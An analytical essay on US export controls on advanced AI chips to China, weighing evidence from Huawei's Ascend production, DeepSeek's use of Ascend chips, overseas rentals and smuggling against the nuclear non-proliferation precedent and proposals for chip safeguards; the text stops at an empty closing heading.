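In 2015 the United States blocked sales of Intel processors to a few Chinese supercomputing centres. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to all buyers in China, along with sales of the equipment Chinese factories need to make them. Huawei, the telecoms company that designs China's leading AI chips, has still increased its output. But it depends partly on foreign components, and the chips it makes in a year provide only a few per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's annual output.

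### What the United States controls

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Each answer takes far less computation than training, but a popular service produces millions a day. Both training and inference need chips that do many calculations at once, and memory fast enough to keep the chips supplied with data.

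American rules rate chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

Factories print a chip's circuits onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which China has never received. SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips for designers such as Huawei), must print fine layers in several passes on older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI, an American research group, expects this method to keep SMIC from going beyond the "5-nanometre" generation of chips before the end of the decade. TSMC of Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's chips, began mass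 production of that generation in 2020.

The United States also restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. South Korean and American companies make most of the world's supply.

Rented computing is the newest target of export controls. A company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet. The chips never enter China, so a rule about shipments to China does not stop this.

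### Four years of changing rules

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for advanced chip factories |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits on chips; from 17 November, licences also for sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more factory equipment |
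| January 2025 | The "AI Diffusion Rule", a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 sales to China, in place of a presumption of refusal |
| May 2026 | Guidance that the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned companies abroad still applies |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres abroad that rent substantial computing to Chinese companies |

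China could still buy some Nvidia chips legally for most of this period. Nvidia designed versions for China that stayed under the 2022 limits, and when the 2023 rule restricted those, it designed a weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too, then let sales resume that summer. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said resuming sales was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of vital materials. The government was thus using the controls for bargaining as well as security.

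In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to approve chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, under certain conditions. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. China may receive at most half as many units of a product as customers in the United States, which would keep it behind the United States while still allowing it to buy the chips.

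The guidance of 31 May clarified a point that the abandoned Diffusion Rule had left in doubt. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, still needed a licence to buy advanced chips, but it could rent the same chips from a data centre that someone else owned.

The rule of 16 November 2026, in force since the 19th, restricts such rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how it works. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres that operate as a linked whole count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites. Those already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

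The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. It also makes foreign foundries more cautious about Chinese customers. A foundry has to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip, and it now has fewer ways to show otherwise. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule aims to prevent companies from using data centres in other countries to get round existing restrictions.

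The United States may tighten its controls further. On 29 November the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would do so if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). The government is also reportedly considering further limits on chipmaking equipment and AI memory (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*).

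### What China had begun before 2022

China was trying to replace foreign chips well before the United States restricted AI chips. In 2014 it created a national investment fund for the chip industry, with about 139 billion yuan (then more than $20 billion). The following year it published an industrial plan, Made in China 2025, with targets for Chinese producers to supply 40% of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Huawei released its first Ascend AI chips in 2018 and 2019.

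The United States had already put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, and in 2020 it barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips. *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes 2019 as the year when many Chinese technology companies first realized that a foreign supplier could suddenly cut them off. It suggests that 2019 was also the best time to develop Chinese chips. If denial gave China's chip industry its sense of urgency, much of that urgency came from the 2019 action against Huawei.

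Huawei and SMIC already had designs, software and a factory process when the broad controls began in October 2022. SMIC was shipping small numbers of 7-nanometre chips by the middle of that year. The industry mainly lacked customers, because Chinese AI companies could buy better chips from Nvidia. The controls gave those companies a reason to try Chinese chips.

The earlier action against Huawei affected Chinese chip designers and factories differently. Huawei lost access to the world's best foundry, which left it with worse or fewer chips, while SMIC gained a large customer that it would probably not have won otherwise. People who say that denial strengthened "China's chip industry" are usually thinking of SMIC.

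### What Huawei can make

Analysts compare chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the method, which divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip. The measure leaves out memory and software, so it shows what a chip could do at best.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would be equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, just under 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents projected for Nvidia. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, but Epoch uses Huawei, the leading designer, as a proxy for the country's progress.

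Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Epoch assumes that the better version of the 950 sells for about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 for $40,000. At those prices, the 950 offers about a third as much arithmetic per dollar as the B300, but roughly the same memory speed per dollar. Memory speed matters more than arithmetic for some kinds of inference.

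Much of the hardware in Huawei's Ascend chips has come from abroad. A teardown of its main 2025 chip, the 910C, found processor dies made by TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024. They had plenty of time to prepare, since the restriction came over two years after the first chip controls. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year.

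| Ascend model | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

By these estimates, about a third of this year's Ascends contain foreign memory. The rest are closer to domestic products, designed around what Chinese suppliers can provide. Huawei gave the 950 smaller dies than the 910C, probably because a less refined manufacturing process produces too many defective large ones. It aimed the 950PR at the stage of inference when the model processes the user's request, because slow memory hurts performance less there than when the model generates its answer.

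Memory will hold Huawei back for several more years. Epoch estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's expected output. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, which is fourteen to twenty times its present output but less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The 2030 forecast is only a rough guide because it looks four years ahead in a fast-changing industry. Both sides could cite these figures, because Huawei's output could grow enormously and still remain far below Nvidia's.

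Factories are short of capacity too. Kok and colleagues reported in November 2026 that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. The 98% figure also covers the many ordinary chips SMIC makes, so the waits are clearer evidence that Chinese companies want more AI chips than China can produce.

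Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres and uses two older models of Huawei's Ascend chip. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images and company statements that it holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s (*Huawei Horinger*). Epoch expects it to reach about 141,000 in early 2028, after a building with Ascend 950 chips opens.

Huawei started clearing the land in October 2023 and had the first building running in June 2025. When the site reached its present size in August 2026, it was two years behind the world record for a single site. That record was about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a two-year lag means a gap of more than tenfold, though comparing single sites doesn't show how much computing each country has in total.

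### Running models on Ascend, and training them

The best evidence that Chinese chips work in demanding everyday use came on 1 December 2026, when DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950. DeepSeek said that these chips already handle substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens (word fragments) a second. The requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, but the system had already processed and stored most of that text from earlier requests, which makes the task much easier. The software also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek can use either.

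Training is harder, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly and a single fault can halt the work. DeepSeek earlier tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis also attributes a delay in DeepSeek's next model to its use of Huawei chips.

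Much of the difficulty is in the software that runs models on the chips. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the Chinese software as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Nvidia improved its software over many years by fixing problems that customers found.

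Denial could plausibly help Huawei most by forcing developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips to make its Ascend chips work. The faults they find help Huawei improve its software and its next chip, and American rules on equipment cannot prevent this learning. Epoch thinks it could raise Ascend's real performance faster than the published specifications suggest, but describes the process as only beginning. DeepSeek's decision to publish its code should spread such improvements to other companies.

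Huawei also connects far more chips in a single high-speed system than Nvidia does. One current system connects 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a planned one would connect 8,192. Indian and Chinese supercomputer designers used the same approach to make up for weaker processors. In Huawei's systems, as in theirs, connecting more chips means the chips spend more time waiting for data from one another.

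Chinese developers have also learned to do more with each chip. SemiAnalysis says they handle many users' requests together and use separate groups of chips to read requests and write answers, partly because chips are scarce. But in the Phoenix article, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, traces DeepSeek's skill to its team's background in computerised trading, where they were used to getting as much speed as possible from hardware. American companies can also adopt methods that Chinese developers publish, and they have more chips to use them on.

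### Rented and smuggled computing

After the controls began, Chinese companies increasingly rented computing abroad as an alternative to relying only on Chinese chips. Overseas rentals now supply about 30% of the computing they use for AI, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected this overseas capacity to grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The November rule threatens that increase, which is about twice as large as Huawei's whole output this year.

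The rule immediately led at least two of Nvidia's server partners to suspend deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tencent, one of China's biggest technology companies, warned that its next AI model could take longer. "It sets everyone back in China", its president, Martin Lau, told investors. Alibaba said it might scale back its data-centre plans.

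If renting was so important, the controls of 2022 to 2025 denied China less computing power than they seemed to. They would have made Chinese companies move their computing outside China, at some extra cost and risk. Those years alone would then be a weak basis for judging the policy, both for critics who cite the success of Chinese models and for supporters who cite the shortage of chips inside China.

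Smuggling is harder to measure. In early December 2026, committees in both houses of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about chips that had reached China illegally. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, describes an eleven-hour closed interview. Huang began by stating that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had not diverted chips to China. By the end, according to the senior Democrat on one of the committees, he had accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted. That account does not include the number of chips diverted, and Nvidia maintains that it followed the law.

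The government's role is also in dispute. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. But the department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List or, by Nvidia's account, send the formal letter that would have required a licence. Pakistan's buyers exploited similar delays between suspicion and action in the 1970s. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the committee's Republican chairman said that Chinese developers were also reportedly using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

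Smuggled parts could help Huawei as well as the companies that use chips. Epoch calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers could provide it in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch considers implausible.

### Beijing's own restrictions

China has discouraged purchases of chips that the United States agreed to sell. It withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Kok and colleagues. American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the lack of an American licence was presumably not the obstacle. The H200 does about as much arithmetic as the H100. On that measure, the shipment is equivalent to roughly two-thirds of all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China, even though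 it has some American licences.

China's government turned away so much computing power during a shortage that it must value something else more. It may want to guarantee Huawei's sales, or to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. If the aim was to avoid that dependence, American denial shaped the decision, because years of changing rules had shown Chinese officials that the supply was unreliable. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, draws this lesson from Huang's troubles, telling Kok and colleagues that China cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American executives.

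But China has protected its technology companies even when foreign technology was available. SemiAnalysis points out that in the 2010s China shut out Google, which was willing to serve Chinese users, partly to build up its own internet industry. Beijing might therefore have favoured Huawei even without the US restrictions. Its chip policy since 2014 makes that more likely, although it let Chinese companies buy Nvidia chips freely until the United States intervened.

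Sales figures can mislead about Beijing's policy. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. This was mainly because of the American licence requirement, as Washington had only just agreed to let sales resume. The fate of the H200 shipment is better evidence, because by then Nvidia was willing to sell and Washington had approved sales.

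### What company data can show

Economists have measured the cost of export controls to American companies more convincingly than the effect on Chinese research. In a staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva (2024) compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar companies, before and after the controls. The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover, and together lost about $130 billion in stock-market value. The study found no evidence that the suppliers moved the business to the United States or friendly countries.

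These results give critics of the controls some support, because lost sales leave room for Chinese suppliers and lost profits leave American companies less money for research. The results do not show whether the Chinese customers invented or made replacements. The study covers export controls in general, many of which predate the 2022 chip rules.

A change in Chinese companies' patents or research spending after the controls does not by itself show that the controls caused it. Washington chose its targets partly because they were the most capable companies in their fields, and they would probably have increased their research anyway. Beijing then gave many of the same companies extra money. A rise in their patents could come from their own plans, from subsidies or from the controls, and a simple comparison with other Chinese companies cannot separate the three. Chinese officials have also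 long rewarded companies for the number of patents they file, so a higher count may not mean better technology.

The shares of four Chinese AI chip designers fell after the American rule in November, and three of them (Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX) reached their lowest prices since listing, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. The rule gave the designers a more protected market by making foreign computing harder for their customers to get. But none of the four has its own factory, and the rule also made it harder for them to use foreign foundries. Investors seem to have been more worried about production than encouraged by the protected market. A week of share prices is thin evidence, and other market news may have contributed.

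Biren said it had already replaced the affected components and services with Chinese or in-house ones. An analyst told Yicai that the restrictions could hurt chip designers' results in the short term but speed up the development of Chinese foundries and equipment. The forced change of supplier thus hurts some Chinese companies and helps others, as Huawei's loss of TSMC did.

### Buying time or building a rival

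Supporters of the controls argue that a computing shortage slows China's AI development and gives the United States time to keep its lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Chinese sources partly agree about the shortage. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) described Chinese technology leaders playing down expectations in January. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms expert, told the state newspaper Global Times that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time". This admission is more credible because state media would rather report the opposite.

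The shortage may have held back Chinese models less than it has limited Chinese computing. Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, yet the AFP article in the Deccan Chronicle describes Chinese developers as "creeping ever closer" to their American rivals. Rented and imported chips explain part of this, as do better methods. Chinese developers may also have benefited from distillation (training one model on another's answers), which American companies are trying to prevent. If the remote-access rule holds, Chinese developers will have to rely much more on computing inside China, so the next year or two will be a better test of the supporters' case than the previous four.

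Opponents of the controls argue that they are creating the competitor that America fears. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* points to Chinese chips that run popular models and are starting to train others, and warns that the centre of AI development could move to China. According to Geopolitechs, a Huawei executive has claimed that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the American restrictions. That claim is hard to reconcile with year-long waits for chips. The DeepSeek release is much better evidence for the opponents' argument, because it shows a leading developer serving its own customers on Ascend chips.

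Both sides have interests in the outcome. Nvidia held an estimated 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, as Kok and colleagues reported, so it had billions of dollars to lose. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang at the December hearing of putting profits ahead of national security. Huawei gains from being seen as a success, and Hugging Face runs a website where developers share open models, many of them Chinese. On the other side, American AI companies benefit if their Chinese competitors are short of chips, and politicians in both American parties want to look tough on China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule as a way to protect "America's lead in the AI race", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

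The two arguments are mostly about different periods, one the next few years and the other the 2030s, so they conflict less than they appear to. The supporters have the better evidence for the near term. Denial can bring a local producer more customers, but Huawei already has more than it can supply. Blocking another shipment of Nvidia chips therefore adds little to Huawei's sales this year and leaves some Chinese developer without computing power. Huawei's output depends on memory, factory processes and equipment, all of which the United States also restricts.

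The opponents' argument is stronger over a longer period. Guaranteed demand makes it safer to invest in new factories, and restrictions on equipment give Chinese toolmakers the same protected market that restrictions on chips give Huawei. Tao reports that SMIC's total capacity grew by about 10% in the year to September 2026, and that the Chinese company NAURA sells machines for etching circuits and depositing thin layers of material. Lithography remains the main gap, and if Chinese companies close it in the 2030s, the controls will have been one reason they tried so hard.

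Without the controls, China would almost certainly have had more AI computing by now, most of it from Nvidia. Huawei might even have had better chips, because it could have kept using TSMC. SMIC would have had less practice at making advanced processors, and DeepSeek would have had little reason to have its engineers work on Ascend software.

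## How AI chips differ from nuclear supplies as things to deny

Goswami expects American chip controls on China to follow the course of the nuclear restrictions on India, but faster. In February 2026 he forecast three to five years of serious difficulty for Chinese chipmaking, domestic chips good enough for most civilian and military uses by 2030, and a more independent rival within a decade. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI developer Anthropic, argued against selling advanced chips to China in January, saying it is "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

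Amodei's comparison exaggerates, because a chip is not a weapon. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes a more careful comparison of an AI chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant, which makes the trained model the equivalent of enriched uranium. Both kinds of equipment are expensive, hard to make and usable for peaceful or dangerous ends. Nuclear suppliers guard centrifuges closely, so even this milder comparison could support strict controls if chips resemble centrifuges in the ways that matter for denial.

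### Goswami's four kinds of denial

Goswami sorts cases by how much of the supply chain the denying countries control and how well they cooperate.

| Category | Control of supply | Cooperation | His example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Gate | High | High | Nuclear technology |
| Fragile Bloc | High | Low | Supercomputers refused to India |
| Paper Wall | Low | High | Biotechnology |
| Hollow Threat | Low | Low | Encryption software in the 1990s |

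He says the chip controls resemble an Iron Gate only at first sight, because the allies' cooperation "is not very smooth", and elsewhere he treats them as a fragile bloc. He places AI itself nearer the Paper Wall, since much of it is software and methods that people can copy. A second table sorts the targets by their research ability and access to other partners. China scores high on both, as India's space programme did.

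Goswami's categories are a useful checklist, but the nuclear record does not fit his "Iron Gate" category well. The suppliers' rules allowed safeguarded sales to India until 1992, and Pakistan bought much of its centrifuge equipment because it was not on the control lists. Goswami also counts Iraq in the 1980s as a complete success for denial, although Iraq imported many of the tools it needed and a war ended its programme. If nuclear denial let more through than he supposes, chip controls could also let many chips through and still work as well as nuclear denial did.

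### A bomb's worth, and a moving frontier

A bomb needs a certain amount of weapons-grade material. Nuclear analysts therefore use the term "breakout time" for the minimum time a country would need to produce enough for one weapon. A country with half that amount cannot build a bomb, and denial achieves much less once it has the full amount. Pakistan did not have to match the output or efficiency of European enrichment plants to build a bomb.

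The United States mainly wants to stay ahead of China in AI. Every extra chip helps a developer a little, so a control that stops only half the shipments still has some effect. Partial denial is therefore more useful for chips than for uranium. But the policy has no natural end, because the suppliers have to keep China behind year after year.

Some dangerous uses of AI may have a threshold. For instance, a model might become good enough to help an amateur make a biological weapon, whether or not a better model existed elsewhere. Better chips and methods steadily lower the cost of reaching any such threshold, so Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing may affect when a capability spreads, and to whom, rather than whether it does.

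### Does rapid progress help the supplier or the target?

Goswami argues that denial works less well the faster a technology changes, because advanced products become common within a few years and control lists fall out of date. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Belfield points out that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation is soon obsolete, so a company that loses access to new ones cannot stay competitive for long.

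The two arguments concern different needs. Goswami is right that a user satisfied with the performance of a 2022 chip will probably be able to buy that performance from a Chinese company before long. But a developer competing to train the best model needs the best chip available that year. Rapid progress therefore shortens the time that a country can be denied any given level of performance, but prolongs its disadvantage at the frontier.

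The nuclear record supports Belfield's view of frontier chips. In Kemp's account, ordinary engineering caught up with the centrifuge because its design stayed the same. Advanced chips, by contrast, are getting harder to make with each generation. Stockpiles do help a denied buyer for a while, however, as Huawei's store of foreign memory chips has shown.

### A product the whole economy uses

Goswami thinks chips are harder to deny than nuclear supplies, mainly because almost every part of a modern economy uses them, whereas enriched uranium has few civilian uses. An embargo on chips therefore costs the suppliers large sales, and he expects their companies to lobby until it is relaxed. It also leaves the target country's own chipmakers a large market, which Argentina's enrichment plant lacked.

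Belfield and his co-authors estimated in 2024 that the most advanced AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A government can block sales of those chips without restricting the trade in chips for cars and washing machines.

This is a good answer for finished chips, though counting units understates their importance when a single chip can cost $40,000. It works less well for factory equipment, because the machines that make AI chips also make processors for phones and laptops. Refusing to sell them therefore affects a much larger industry and gives many more Chinese companies a reason to develop substitutes.

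The large civilian market for AI chips also makes denial more damaging, so countries try harder to overcome it. A country without enrichment can buy reactor fuel abroad, but one without enough AI chips may fall behind in research, business software and defence at the same time.

### Few suppliers, but easy smuggling

The clearest advantage chip controls have over nuclear ones is that the supply of advanced chips is more concentrated. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, whereas some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company. American tools are in nearly every Chinese chip factory, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. Pakistan could look for another seller of inverters when Britain stopped selling them, but only one company makes extreme-ultraviolet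 machines.

Finished chips are easier to hide than nuclear material. They are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at ports cannot find them, and inspectors cannot use the chemical and radiation measurements that help them account for uranium. But smugglers would need to move thousands of chips to make a significant difference, and a large data centre is visible in satellite images.

Copying a trained model can also bypass the controls altogether. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are a file that anyone can copy, and someone who obtains them can run the model with far less computing power than it took to train. Goswami gives the example of LLaMA, whose weights the American company Meta released in 2023. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel, because a bomb design is of little use to someone without fissile material. Copying weights undermines efforts to deny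 a particular model more than efforts to deny computing power in general, because training the next model and running a popular service still require many chips.

### Access without inspectors

Chip controls have no equivalent of the NPT's exchange of trade for inspection. American laboratories must test H200s before shipment, but no inspectors visit Chinese data centres afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume somebody can check who uses a chip after its sale, whether it has passed through a third country, and whether a restricted company is renting it. The controls provide no way to check any of this.

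Without such a bargain, a Chinese hospital or university cannot reliably get restricted chips by proving that its work is harmless. It can only buy Chinese chips, rent or smuggle restricted ones, or go without. India opened eight more reactors to inspectors once it could get uranium in return, which suggests that some buyers would accept similar terms for chips.

Inspection can encourage domestic production, as it did in Brazil, where the government paid more to produce at home so that it could keep inspectors out. Offering chips in exchange for inspection would probably attract civilian users but do little to restrain a military programme.

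### Rivals instead of a common danger

American and Soviet officials could sit in the same suppliers' group because neither government wanted more countries to have the bomb. Most states later accepted that aim by joining the NPT, but they still argue about how far export controls should restrict peaceful use. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes this dispute. China has never renounced advanced AI, and no treaty requires it to. According to Belfield, the allies that join the chip controls do so because they worry about Chinese capabilities and value their ties with Washington.

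The lack of a shared norm makes denial harder to sustain. Countries outside the alliance have little reason to help enforce the controls, and Chinese leaders can present making chips at home as a matter of national survival. China can also retaliate, which India could not do in 1974. Goswami notes that China produces about 60% of the world's gallium and 80% of its germanium, both used in chipmaking, and has restricted exports of them.

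CoCom is the closer precedent in this respect, because its members were allies trying to stay ahead of a rival bloc. But unlike China, which has been a major customer of Nvidia, the Soviet Union was never a major customer of Western computer companies.

### An example with invented numbers

In an invented example, a country imports 100 units of computing a year and makes 20 itself, and its output grows by 30% a year. If suppliers cut off all its imports, its output grows by 60% a year instead, because local producers have the market to themselves.

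| Year | Supply that year, open trade | Supply that year, denial | Total so far, open trade | Total so far, denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 20 | 120 | 20 |
| 2 | 134 | 51 | 380 | 103 |
| 4 | 157 | 131 | 681 | 316 |
| 5 | 174 | 210 | 855 | 526 |
| 6 | 197 | 336 | 1,052 | 861 |
| 7 | 225 | 537 | 1,277 | 1,398 |

Denial makes the domestic industry larger from year 1, and by year 5 it is nearly three times the size it would have been with open trade. Yet until year 5 the country gets less computing each year than trade would have provided, and its cumulative total stays lower until year 7. At the end of year 4, that total is under half of what it would have been with trade. Someone who looked only at the factories would conclude almost immediately that denial had backfired, even though it was still limiting how much the country could compute.

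The result is sensitive to how much denial speeds up growth. If output under denial grows by 40% a year instead of 60%, it takes until year 8 for yearly supply to exceed what it would have been without denial, and until year 11 for the accumulated total to do so. Old chips wear out or become obsolete, so a country's usable computing power would pass that point between the two dates.

The example makes the backfire claim look stronger in one way, because it keeps imports at 100 units although foreign chips improve every year. If imports also grew by 30% a year, yearly supply under denial would overtake supply without denial in year 9 with domestic growth of 60% a year, and not until year 25 with 40%. But a government that favoured its own producers would limit imports anyway, as Beijing has done with the H200, so denial would deprive it of fewer chips.

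Denial can thus speed up the growth of a country's industry and still leave the country behind for years, so whether it is worthwhile depends on when the lead matters. In a submission on export controls, Anthropic told the US government that powerful AI might emerge by 2027 and give the first nation to build it a decisive advantage. On that view, the early years in the table matter most. If the benefits of AI instead build up over decades, as those of electricity did, the later rows matter more, and a temporary lead could fail to justify spurring a larger Chinese industry. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first view, which could still be right.

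### Proposals for a suppliers' group

Several writers want a separate international group for chip controls. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Wolf and Weinstein argued in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed* that a core group of allies should create a new export control regime alongside the existing four. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* reports that allies and some chip companies wanted to replace the Wassenaar Arrangement. An article in Just Security proposes a narrower group of a few countries that make chipmaking tools.

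Wassenaar is poorly suited to such controls because Russia can veto them. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes an alternative the European Union has considered. EU members would adopt controls that the rest of Wassenaar supports, even if Russia vetoes them.

The closest thing to a suppliers' club for chips is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. The EU joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). But the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* notes that the declaration is non-binding and introduces no new chip policies. Supporters say the initiative is meant to seize opportunities rather than restrict trade, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

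A group of toolmaking countries could be effective with very few members, since so few make the critical machines. The members would also have to agree on who bears the losses. Commercial rivalry helped to weaken the nuclear suppliers' rules in 1975, and a Dutch or Japanese company that gives up Chinese customers will want assurance that its American rivals are not quietly keeping theirs.

### Chips in return for safeguards

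Belfield's own proposal is closer to the NPT. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the safety rules of a new international AI agency. The agreement would start with a register of chips, and as few as six companies would need to report to it. Audits would follow, and chips made later would contain security features, including one that shows roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message.

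*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that buyers in countries Washington distrusts might welcome such features as a way to prove they were complying with a licence. In March 2026 the US government was reportedly considering a cruder exchange, in which foreign governments would have to invest in American data centres or give security assurances before their countries could receive 200,000 chips or more, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026).

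The number of inspections seems manageable. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cited estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, only some of them with advanced AI chips. He calculated that inspecting those and the chip factories might take about as many visits as the IAEA already makes. Companies have built many more data centres since then, though he allowed for growth. Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. Sastry and colleagues warn that visits could expose commercial or military secrets and that governments would probably find monitoring of the computations themselves too intrusive.

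Belfield concedes that his scheme would encourage smuggling and home production, divide countries into haves and have-nots, and perhaps antagonise China. He replies that existing controls already encourage smuggling and home production, and that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access. He wrote in 2024 that most assessments had found smuggling "relatively small and insignificant", a claim that looks weaker after this year's congressional hearings. It is also unclear whether China would want the offer. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai says American exemptions for small chip orders come with "stringent preconditions", possibly including monitoring throughout the chips' working lives.

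### The argument over the analogy

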